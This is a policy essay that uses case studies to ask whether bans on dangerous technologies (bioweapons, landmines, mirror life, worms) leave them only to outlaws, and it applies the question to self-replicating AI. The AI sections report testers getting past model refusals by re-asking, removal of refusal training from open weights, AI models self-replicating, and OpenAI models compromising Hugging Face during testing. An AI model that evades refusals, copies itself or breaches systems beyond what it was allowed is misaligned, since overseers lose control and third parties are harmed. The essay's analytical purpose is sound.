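Some historians add that disarmament helped Germany, because it had no old tanks and aircraft and so re-equipped with new designs. This is partly true, but much of the German tank force of 1939 was light and poorly armed, and the navy started the war with only 57 submarines, about half of them small coastal boats. A country that had kept building through the 1920s would have had more weapons of every kind.

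The slogan about outlaws fits this case poorly. The officers who broke the treaty in 1925 belonged to the same army that would have held the weapons lawfully, so the ban did not hand German weapons to worse people. Germany's rulers became far more dangerous in 1933 for political reasons, although resentment of Versailles, including its military clauses, helped the Nazis win support. From then on Hitler made little attempt to hide his breaches of the treaty. Most of the rearmament happened in Germany over the next six years, when Britain and France could have enforced the ban but chose not to.

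### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, after a review concluded that they added little to a country with nuclear weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It came into force in 1975 with no system for checking compliance, so the Soviet Union, unlike Germany, did not have to move weapons work abroad to escape inspectors.

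The Soviet leadership expanded its programme at almost the same time. The standard history, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), draws on interviews with Soviet scientists, Central Committee papers and declassified Western documents. It describes how the government set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology organisation, to manage secret work to genetically engineer disease agents. Estimates of the programme's total workforce in the late 1980s, including military laboratories, reach 60,000 people or more. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that the programme cost billions of roubles and added nothing to the country's security.

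The expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme has been attributed partly to scientists who wanted funding. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind after decades of political persecution, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that molecular biology had military uses. That argument brought in money that a civilian case might not have. The armed forces already wanted better weapons, and many officials believed the Americans were still making theirs in secret. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has written that double agents passed Moscow false reports of a continuing US programme.

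The worst known accident of the Soviet programme happened in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, where anthrax killed at least 66 people in April and May 1979. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, but American agencies suspected a military laboratory in the city. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised Nixon's government to give up biological weapons, led a team that interviewed survivors and relatives. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) maps where the victims were on Monday 2 April. Most lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the laboratory. Animals died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away, and the wind that day blew from the north.

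The laboratory belonged to the defence ministry, not Biopreparat, and had existed before the convention, so the ban did not create the danger. But secrecy made the consequences worse. Officials did not tell local doctors what had happened, the security police took away hospital records, and the government repeated the story about meat for more than a decade. An open laboratory can also have an accident, but its neighbours have a better chance of prompt treatment, and other laboratories can learn from the mistake. Secrecy therefore raises k in the inequality, the harm from each unit of outlaw activity.

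The Soviet programme stayed hidden from the outside world much longer than the German schools did. Western governments had suspicions but no clear picture until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. The work was easier to hide because a biotechnology institute has ordinary reasons to own most of the equipment involved, and because the Soviet state controlled travel, publication and the press. Secrecy kept scientists in separate compartments and prevented them from publishing their best results, but a superpower had the resources to work under these constraints for nearly two decades.

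### Would an American programme have restrained Moscow?

After the United States gave up its weapons programme, the largest one left belonged to the Soviet Union, which was cheating. Critics of the convention cite this as proof that the United States disarmed alone, and some think an American arsenal would have given Moscow a reason to stop.

The history before 1969 is evidence that keeping the American biological weapons programme would not have stopped the Soviet one. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s and continued throughout the 26 years in which the United States had its own programme. American presidents also had nuclear weapons with which to deter a biological attack. And if Soviet officials expanded their work partly because they thought the Americans were cheating, an open American programme would have confirmed their fears.

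Chemical weapons allow a rough comparison, because the United States kept those. It stopped making them in 1969 but kept a large stockpile, and about 28,000 tonnes remained to be destroyed under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The Soviet Union built a larger stockpile, and Russia declared 40,000 tonnes. Supporters of the Reagan administration's decision to make new chemical weapons in the 1980s argued that it pushed Moscow towards the convention, which does have inspections. They may be partly right, but Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy on many kinds of weapon at the time, and an American arsenal had not stopped the Soviet one from growing.

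Some of the Soviet expansion might still have been a response to the American withdrawal. Soviet planners knew that the Americans had left the field, and a weapon is worth more when only one side has it. But new genetic engineering techniques would have arrived in the early 1970s even without the convention, and they gave Soviet scientists a strong argument for expansion. Nobody can say how large the programme would have been without the convention.

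The 1972 convention also affected countries besides the two superpowers. Nixon's advisers had worried that American work was showing poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Iraq and South Africa later ran secret programmes, but most governments never tried. The convention failed to stop the signatory with the most capable programme, but it seems to have worked better on countries with only a mild interest.

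### What secrecy cost Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect led by Shoko Asahara, shows how secrecy hampers a group without a state behind it. In the mid-1990s it had around 10,000 followers in Japan, many with science degrees, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It tried to make biological and chemical weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) is the most detailed account. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, led the study for CNAS, an American security think tank. His team interviewed senior members of the sect in prison, some of them on death row.

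Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. The sect released what it believed were dangerous agents several times in the early 1990s, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. In one case the bacteria were a harmless strain. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a review of Danzig's work, calls the programme the most extensive biological weapons effort any non-state group has attempted, and notes that analysts had paid it much less attention than the chemical attacks.

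Aum's chemical programme did kill people. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people, one of whom died years later. On 20 March 1995 they attacked the Tokyo underground. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured, though most people who went to hospital had mild symptoms or none. Aum also murdered one man with a different nerve agent.

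Dozens of Aum Shinrikyo members worked on the group's chemical programme, and its main plant is often estimated to have cost $30 million. That is more than $1 million for each of the 22 deaths. A month after the Tokyo attack, two men killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb that cost a few thousand dollars.

The need to hide directly caused part of that setback. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin near Aum's compound. The sect stopped work at the plant, disguised it and destroyed most of its sarin. When Asahara learned in March that police raids were coming, members hurriedly made a small, impure batch for the subway attack. With its earlier stock and more time, the sect would probably have killed many more people.

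The other failures are harder to blame on secrecy. Danzig and his colleagues describe repeated accidents, bizarre ideas and a rigid hierarchy in which nobody could safely tell Asahara that a project was not working. Aum gave scientific work to loyal members instead of hiring experts. It could hardly have recruited openly while planning murder, but a less strange organisation might have chosen better from the people it had.

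Aum also worked under much less pressure than a similar group would face now. Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation, and after Matsumoto they treated an innocent local man as their main suspect. Japan had no specific law against making sarin until weeks after the Tokyo attack. The sect was hiding its intention to kill more than the breach of any weapons ban, so the case shows how secrecy made its work harder but gives little evidence of how much a ban adds to that difficulty. With an earlier law, the police could have acted on the traces found near the compound without first proving who had attacked Matsumoto.

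The attack persuaded many people that far worse would follow. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that senior American politicians and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared occurred in the next 25 years. The record suggests that the need for secrecy greatly hampers small groups using these weapons, because they need buildings, materials and a long period of trial and error. An outlaw who could download the finished product would avoid much of that difficulty.

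### Who still uses anti-personnel mines

Aum needed a specialised plant to make its weapon, but anti-personnel mines are cheap and simple, and guerrilla groups make their own. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer mines that a person sets off by stepping on them or coming near, and requires members to destroy their stocks within four years. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined.

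The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities, tracks compliance with the mine ban treaty in its yearly report, Landmine Monitor. The 2026 edition found new use of mines by the armed forces of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Armed groups also laid mines in Myanmar, Colombia, India, Pakistan and nine African countries. The report noted an investigation by the group Bellingcat suggesting that the United States had dropped mines in Iran in 2026, which the White House would not discuss.

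Of those five governments, only Ukraine's belongs to the treaty, which makes it an outlaw actor in this report's sense, although it is defending itself against an invasion. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) quotes the Monitor's finding that Ukraine has been using and making mines, including some that it 3D-prints or drops from drones. Another possible breach is on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, which are both members. In July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodian troops of laying new mines that maimed its soldiers, and Cambodia replied that the mines were old. The 2026 Monitor found evidence of new use there but did not confirm who was responsible.

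The treaty has cut the supply of mines more clearly than it has cut casualties. About 50 countries once made them. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* lists 12 non-members that still reserve the right to produce them, of which only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively producing or developing any. Members had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, which can't be laid now whatever happens to the treaty.

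Casualties from mines and unexploded weapons fell and then rose again. Estimates from the 1990s of around 26,000 people a year were little better than guesses. The Monitor recorded about 9,000 in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013. Wars in Syria, Yemen, Ukraine and Myanmar then helped to push the number up to 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025, the highest total since 2020 according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Civilians made up 84 per cent of the 2025 casualties, and half of those civilians were children.

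Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, accounted for half of the 2025 total. This roughly fits the slogan, but it doesn't show that the ban caused the casualties there. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the Monitor began in 1999. In Syria the increase came largely from refugees returning to land that was already mined, so it is a poor measure of new use. It is just as hard to credit the treaty alone for the fall before 2013, because several heavily mined countries, such as Angola, had ended their civil wars.

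Home-made mines could be a case of outlaws making a weapon that lawful producers have given up. They caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than the 1,540 from factory-made anti-personnel mines. As lawful producers and exporters left the market, armed groups had more reason to build their own. But insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan also turned to home-made bombs because the materials were widely available. The recent growth in casualties has also come from factory-made mines, whose recorded casualties tripled between 2020 and 2024. Governments with their own supplies were responsible for much of that growth.

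### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. Finland announced two weeks later that it would prepare to leave too. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, and the treaty now has 162 members.

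All five governments were responding to Russia, which had never joined the treaty and had used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine. They argued that the treaty restricted Russia's neighbours but not Russia. The four ministers wrote that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border. This is the most serious form of the outlaw objection, because the states bound by the ban feared an attack by the state that had stayed outside it.

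The International Campaign to Ban Landmines points out that military leaders in Latvia, Estonia and Finland had recently seen less need for anti-personnel mines. In January 2024 the head of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that more modern weapons could do the same job and that mines were ineffective against mechanised infantry. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could be defended without leaving the treaty. The Finnish military said in 2022 that it did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability. As late as October 2024, Finland and other Nordic countries issued a statement urging every state to join the treaty. These assessments may have changed for good reasons as the war went on, but Finland has not published the review behind its decision to leave.

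Defenders of the treaty reply that it was written to apply in war, including war against countries that have not joined. An exemption for any member with a dangerous neighbour would cover most of the states that have a reason to lay mines. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned that the consensus against mines was starting to fracture and rejected the idea that some mines are safe for civilians. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign, pointed to Lebanon, which joined in the middle of a conflict.

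Ukraine could not lawfully leave the treaty, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while a member is at war. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the war with Russia ended, arguing that the invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it had joined. The campaign answers that the treaty applies "under any circumstances" and has no provision for suspension. This reading of the text is convincing, but under it a country being invaded must give up a weapon the invader is using against it.

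The withdrawals are already affecting supply. According to The National, Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and officials have suggested they might export some to allies. Finland plans to begin making one million in 2028. Together, these mines would equal nearly 30 per cent of the number that members had destroyed since the treaty began. This growth comes from lawful actors who stopped complying because an outlaw had not complied. A ban can therefore stop restraining lawful actors even when outlaws gain no new customers, staff or territory from it.

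It is uncertain how much the mines would help. Russian minefields badly slowed Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, which suggests that mines have more military value than the Baltic commanders' earlier remarks allowed for. But those minefields also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty permits, and Russia covered the minefields with artillery and drones. The withdrawing countries gain only what anti-personnel mines add to such a defence, mainly by slowing soldiers clearing a path on foot. They would lay the mines on their own territory, and their citizens would have to live with any that remained.

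## How lawful research helps and hinders those who ignore a ban

Insurgents can make mines without anyone else's research, but they could not have invented gene editing or trained a large AI model. For technologies like these, outlaws depend on universities and companies for methods, tools and trained people, and they lose that help when lawful researchers stop. But lawful researchers also find weaknesses, repair them and warn the public. Defence loss is the protection the public loses when those researchers stop studying the banned technology.

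In the inequality, cutting off what outlaws can borrow from lawful researchers lowers k, the harm from each unit of outlaw activity. It can even make r negative if some outlaws have to give up. Losing the defences that lawful research would have produced raises k. A ban is more likely to make outlaws less dangerous if it comes early, while they still need a lot from lawful researchers.

### The case for never creating mirror life

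Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. Mirror life would be built entirely from the reversed forms. Nobody has made it, but a few scientists were working towards it, partly because mirror bacteria could manufacture mirror molecules, which resist breakdown in the body and might make good drugs.

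In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had wanted to create mirror bacteria, recommended that nobody do so. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), explains that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to identify an invader, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. The immune system clears the ordinary bacteria that often get through the skin, gut and lungs, but mirror bacteria might survive and multiply.

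Mirror bacteria might also do well outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. They could probably find food, since common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

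They did not think safeguards would be enough. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but once it existed, someone else could remove the dependence fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might save some patients and crops, but nobody could spread them through whole ecosystems. WHO also thinks it would probably be impossible to protect every affected species.

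Some of the biology is in dispute. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that a Dr Perrin thought the scientists had said too little about how the immune system might respond and about the huge range of existing drugs. If Perrin is right, mirror bacteria would be less dangerous and research into defences would be worth more.

Adamala and colleagues would forbid both research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and the production of a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would not restrict work on individual mirror molecules. They want anyone who tries to make a mirror bacterium to face several difficult, slow and expensive steps.

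### Could malicious actors do it without help?

One reply is that malicious people would go ahead anyway. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the 2024 paper, has lent this some support. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him as saying that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work.

*A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, by a RAND Corporation scientist in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the opposite case. It argues that people who want to cause a catastrophe can't do the long and costly groundwork by themselves, so the way to stop them is "to not do their work for them". The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that creating mirror microbes would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Aum Shinrikyo failed to make a working weapon even from bacteria that others had studied for decades.

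Church and the RAND scientist could both be right, because starting work on a mirror bacterium is much easier than finishing one. Chemists can already make some large mirror proteins and long stretches of mirror DNA. But nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts, and someone working in secret would have to solve that problem too.

The RAND argument is weaker when applied to governments. Many could afford half a billion dollars, and the Soviet Union spent far more on biological weapons. But mirror bacteria would be a very poor weapon for a state, since they could spread back to the country that released them. Two scientists who co-wrote the 2024 paper say in Think Global Health that they find it hard to imagine anyone using them that way, and worry more about an extremist group that wants to do as much harm as possible. Such a group would have the strongest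 motive to make mirror bacteria but, for now, the least ability.

The same two authors concede that once the technology works, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined person. A ban would therefore have to come before lawful scientists finish the groundwork. In March 2026 a United Nations scientific advisory board warned that continued progress would widen the range of people who might try, according to BBC Science Focus.

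If the RAND scientist is right, lawful researchers leaving the field would prevent most outlaw work on mirror life, the reverse of what the slogan predicts, and r in the inequality would be close to −1. The ban would also prevent mistakes by well-meaning people. According to Noema, the technical report behind the 2024 paper warned that ordinary, well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life if nobody raised serious concerns. One of the scientists imagined a drug company promising that its version was completely safe.

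### The moratorium debate in 2026

So far the halt is mostly voluntary. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) knew of no researchers trying to create mirror bacteria, and it urged public and private funders to commit not to fund such work.

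UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* recounts. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the magazine he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed.

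Others think a broad moratorium would be premature. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, says in MIT Technology Review's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (April 2026) that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. According to *Mirror Life*, an essay on his position, he compares a moratorium to banning alternating current before electrification. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the biochemist Andrew Ellington makes a similar comparison to banning the transistor.

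These comparisons are weaker than they sound. Engineers had no good substitute for the transistor, but chemists can already make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, as the Carnegie Endowment points out. Zhu's argument about what a ban should cover is stronger. He wants to build a mirror ribosome, the machinery that makes proteins, because it could greatly speed up drug discovery, but it is also one of the parts a mirror cell would need.

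In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, five scholars proposed a middle position. They argue that a permanent ban could itself do harm, and would have researchers stop at agreed points to decide whether to continue. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had also signed the 2024 paper. The RAND scientist replied to this proposal that deliberation works for people who follow rules, but that research must stop early enough that people who ignore the rules can't complete the rest. That might mean giving up useful science.

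### How far open-weight models trail the best

Someone who ignores an AI ban doesn't need to repeat the underlying research, because anyone can download a finished open-weight model. Violators' capabilities therefore depend largely on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which run only on computers their developers control.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The time since that date, or the lag, averaged four months. It rose to six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with.

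*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested AI models' hacking abilities. The institute gave models 70 short tasks and several longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps across a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the longer attacks. For most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged closed ones by six to ten months.

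Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a newer estimate for hacking, from October 2026, based on GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

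The general estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is probably too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies sometimes keep their best closed models to themselves. AISI, however, may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the most out of them.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability when the best models improve quickly. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, it was better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models.

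### What different AI bans would do to the lag

A ban on running self-replicating AI would barely affect these figures. Companies would keep training better models, some would keep publishing the parameters, and outlaws would keep downloading them. Few lawful developers would leave the field, so outlaws would gain little from their absence. The ban could still let the police act before a replicator has broken into anything.

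A worldwide ban on releasing model weights would hinder outlaws more. If they were stuck with models four to seven months behind the best while lawful development continued, they would be 16 to 19 months behind after a year. They could narrow the gap somewhat by training the old models further, writing better software around them or stealing new ones. A ban in the United States alone would achieve much less, because Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release their models from China.

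If a halt stopped frontier training, meaning the training of models more capable than today's best, but let less advanced developers continue, open-weight models would catch up with the frontier. Outlaws would then have models as good as anyone's, but no better than the best that existed when the halt began. Defenders would also have more time to find and repair the flaws that a model of that ability can exploit.

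The 10^25 threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill could have roughly this result. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The model scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. So an open-weight developer can get close to a recent frontier model without reaching the compute limit, although the bill's clause on precursor traits might still apply. If the halt covered all further training, outlaws would be left with the models they already had.

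None of these bans could recall models already downloaded. A company can withdraw a closed model by switching off its servers, but an open-weight model is a set of files on other people's computers. Users can copy the files to a private machine, pass them on and remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers usually got past the refusal by asking again. Destroying mines reduces the number left, but deleted copies of a model can all be replaced from a single surviving copy.

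People who ignore a ban can therefore do at least what the models already downloaded allow, and each new release can raise that minimum. Models of a given ability also become easier to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

### Who discovered what is known about AI self-replication

Lawful testers did most of the early public research on AI self-replication. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, tested an early version of GPT-4 with OpenAI's permission. Google DeepMind published tests of its own models in 2024. That December, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba had made working copies of themselves. In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for the separate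 skills that replication requires.

A ban on running replicators, with no exemption for research, would have allowed some of this work. The tests of GPT-4 and most of RepliBench involved individual steps, such as setting up a language model on a new server. The Fudan experiments produced a working copy, so they would have been the most likely to break such a law if it had applied in China. The ban would have stopped the kind of study that most directly tests whether all the steps work together.

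Some experiments might not need an exemption. If approved copies don't count as self-replication, a researcher could approve up to ten copies on a sealed network. A study of uncontrolled spread, where copies make more copies until something stops them, would be harder to fit under that rule.

A ban on AI models that are able to self-replicate, like the one in the Beijing red lines, could discourage even the step-by-step tests. Developers would have a reason not to test for the ability, because finding it would show that they had broken the law. The law could reduce this problem by protecting developers who report the result promptly and stop using the model.

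Banning the release of weights would weaken defence in a different way, by denying researchers and defenders models they can now download. The Fudan team did not need permission from Meta or Alibaba because it could download their models. AISI says some safety research requires access to the weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

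The replication studies are useful partly because they show which barriers work. RepliBench, for instance, found that models in early 2025 struggled with the identity checks at cloud companies, which suggests that stricter checks would be worth having. Someone ignoring a ban could use the same result to work on getting past the checks. But they can find that barrier by trying to rent a server, whereas cloud companies may not know how much depends on their checks until someone tells them.

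Publishing security fixes can help attackers directly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the AI model GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. Without the fixes, the flaws would have remained, so the better remedy is to deliver fixes to users faster.

A research exemption also creates risks. OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so lawful testing can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Every exempt laboratory adds another chance of an escape. Limiting the exemption to sealed networks, capping the number of copies and requiring laboratories to report accidents would keep most of the benefit and reduce this risk.

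Weapons treaties already exempt some research. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each country keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medicine and protection, subject to inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention permits protective work without a fixed limit or inspections, which makes it much easier for a government to describe a weapons programme as defence.

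### Protection for good-faith hackers

Computer security has had the same problem for decades, because a researcher looking for a flaw may have to do some of the same things as a criminal hacker. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify.

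The policy is only guidance. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later attorney general could withdraw it. Belgium went further in 2023 with a law that protects people who look for flaws without the owner's permission, as long as they follow set rules, including prompt reporting. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no specific defence for security research, although the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was working on one.

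Surveys suggest that legal risk discourages researchers. In a 2016 survey published by a working group of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60 per cent of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. The respondents chose to take part and were describing what they might do. The question was also about reporting flaws to companies, so some respondents may have done the research anyway and published it without telling the company, or kept it to themselves.

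Individual cases are better evidence that legal threats can delay warnings. In 2001 Edward Felten of Princeton withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music copy protection after the recording industry threatened him with legal action, and presented it four months later. In 2005 his student Alex Halderman found security flaws in software that Sony BMG's music CDs installed on customers' computers. He delayed publishing for several weeks to consult lawyers, while customers remained exposed. In 2008 a court stopped three MIT students from giving a conference talk on flaws in Boston's subway tickets, but the organisers had already handed out the students' slides.

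These cases show delays more clearly than research that never happened, which is hard to count because nobody publishes it. There is also no good before-and-after study of the 2022 policy. But the people in these cases mostly faced civil lawsuits, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill carries prison sentences. Under a law like that, a university's lawyers would probably want an exemption in the statute before letting anyone test a replicator, and a promise of restraint from prosecutors might not satisfy them.

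## Who spreads computer worms, and who could run self-replicating AI

Computer worms are the closest precedent for self-replicating AI, and releasing one is already a crime in most countries. Since the 1980s, the known worm writers have gone from students and hobbyists to a mix that includes criminals and governments. This shift at first appears to fit the slogan that if a technology is outlawed, only outlaws will have it.

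Worms never had many lawful uses that a ban could end. One exception came around 1980, when John Shoch and Jon Hupp at Xerox's research centre in California wrote worms that divided large calculations among idle office computers overnight. Their 1982 paper describes a night when a faulty copy crashed about 100 machines and they had to send out an emergency command to stop the remaining copies.

### From students to governments

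On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to cause widespread trouble on the internet. He apparently meant it to spread quietly, but it repeatedly copied itself onto the same machines until they became unusable. It reached perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those then connected. A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which was two years old when he released the worm. In 1990 a judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. He later became a professor at MIT.

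Most self-copying programs of the 1990s were viruses, which attach themselves to other files and usually spread when somebody opens one. The security researcher Sarah Gordon interviewed people who wrote viruses and reported in 1994 that many were teenagers or students whose moral views were normal for their age and who tended to lose interest as they grew up. A few virus writers went to prison. A British court sentenced Christopher Pile to 18 months in 1995 for writing two viruses, and an American court sentenced David Smith to 20 months in 2002 for Melissa, which had spread by email in 1999.

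In May 2000, an email worm called ILOVEYOU reached tens of millions of computers. Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila, had created it to steal passwords so that he could use the internet without paying. The Philippines had no law against what he had done, so prosecutors dropped the case. The country's Congress passed such a law in June, too late to apply to him.

Money became a common motive around 2003, when worms such as Sobig began turning infected computers into relays for spam. Amateurs kept writing worms for a while. Sven Jaschan, a German teenager, wrote the Netsky and Sasser worms in 2004, and the security company Sophos blamed them for about 70 per cent of the infections reported to it in the first half of that year. Acquaintances turned him in after Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward, and he received a suspended sentence.

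Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, infected millions of computers. A later version installed a spam program and fake antivirus software that prompted users to pay. Investigators have suspected criminals in Ukraine, partly because the first version did not infect computers with a Ukrainian keyboard setting, but no court has publicly convicted anyone of writing it.

Governments were also spreading worms by 2010, when researchers discovered Stuxnet. It had damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium, and journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. In May 2017, WannaCry locked files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded a ransom to release them. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed in June. It also demanded a ransom, but its victims had no way to recover their files,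 and several governments said Russian military intelligence had aimed it at Ukraine. Both 2017 worms relied on a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed in secret and then lost.

Some worm writers were still students. In 2016 three young Americans, among them Paras Jha of Rutgers University, wrote Mirai, which took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other household devices. They used it to knock rival Minecraft hosting companies offline and to make money from fake clicks on advertisements. When the police seemed close to catching them, Jha published the code, and other people soon used it for larger attacks. One in October 2016 made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for much of a day. A British hacker hired to attack a Liberian telephone company used another version, which accidentally knocked about 900,000 internet customers in Germany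 offline. Jha and his two partners avoided prison by helping the FBI.

The newest worms spread through packages, the ready-made code that programmers download and build into their own software. Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 packages on npm, the main library for JavaScript programmers, in September 2025, and a second version infected several hundred more in November. Both stole passwords and access keys. Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency company, later linked the theft of about $8.5 million from its users to keys exposed by the second version. Nobody has publicly identified who wrote Shai-Hulud. Security companies attributed CanisterWorm, a similar worm from March 2026, to a criminal group called TeamPCP.

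### A worm meant to repair computers

In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that searched for computers infected by another worm, Blaster. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch for the flaw both worms exploited, and restarted the computer. It would delete itself once the computer's date reached 2004.

Welchia's unknown author seems to have wanted to help. But the worm searched for new machines so aggressively that it clogged the networks it was supposed to protect. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the US Navy's internal network, and on some networks it caused more trouble than Blaster had.

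Welchia is an example of the unilateralist's curse. A ban should cover worms like this one, though it might have deterred a careful person and would not have deterred a confident one. Jaschan, too, said he wrote the first Netsky to remove other people's worms.

### Did criminal law change who writes worms?

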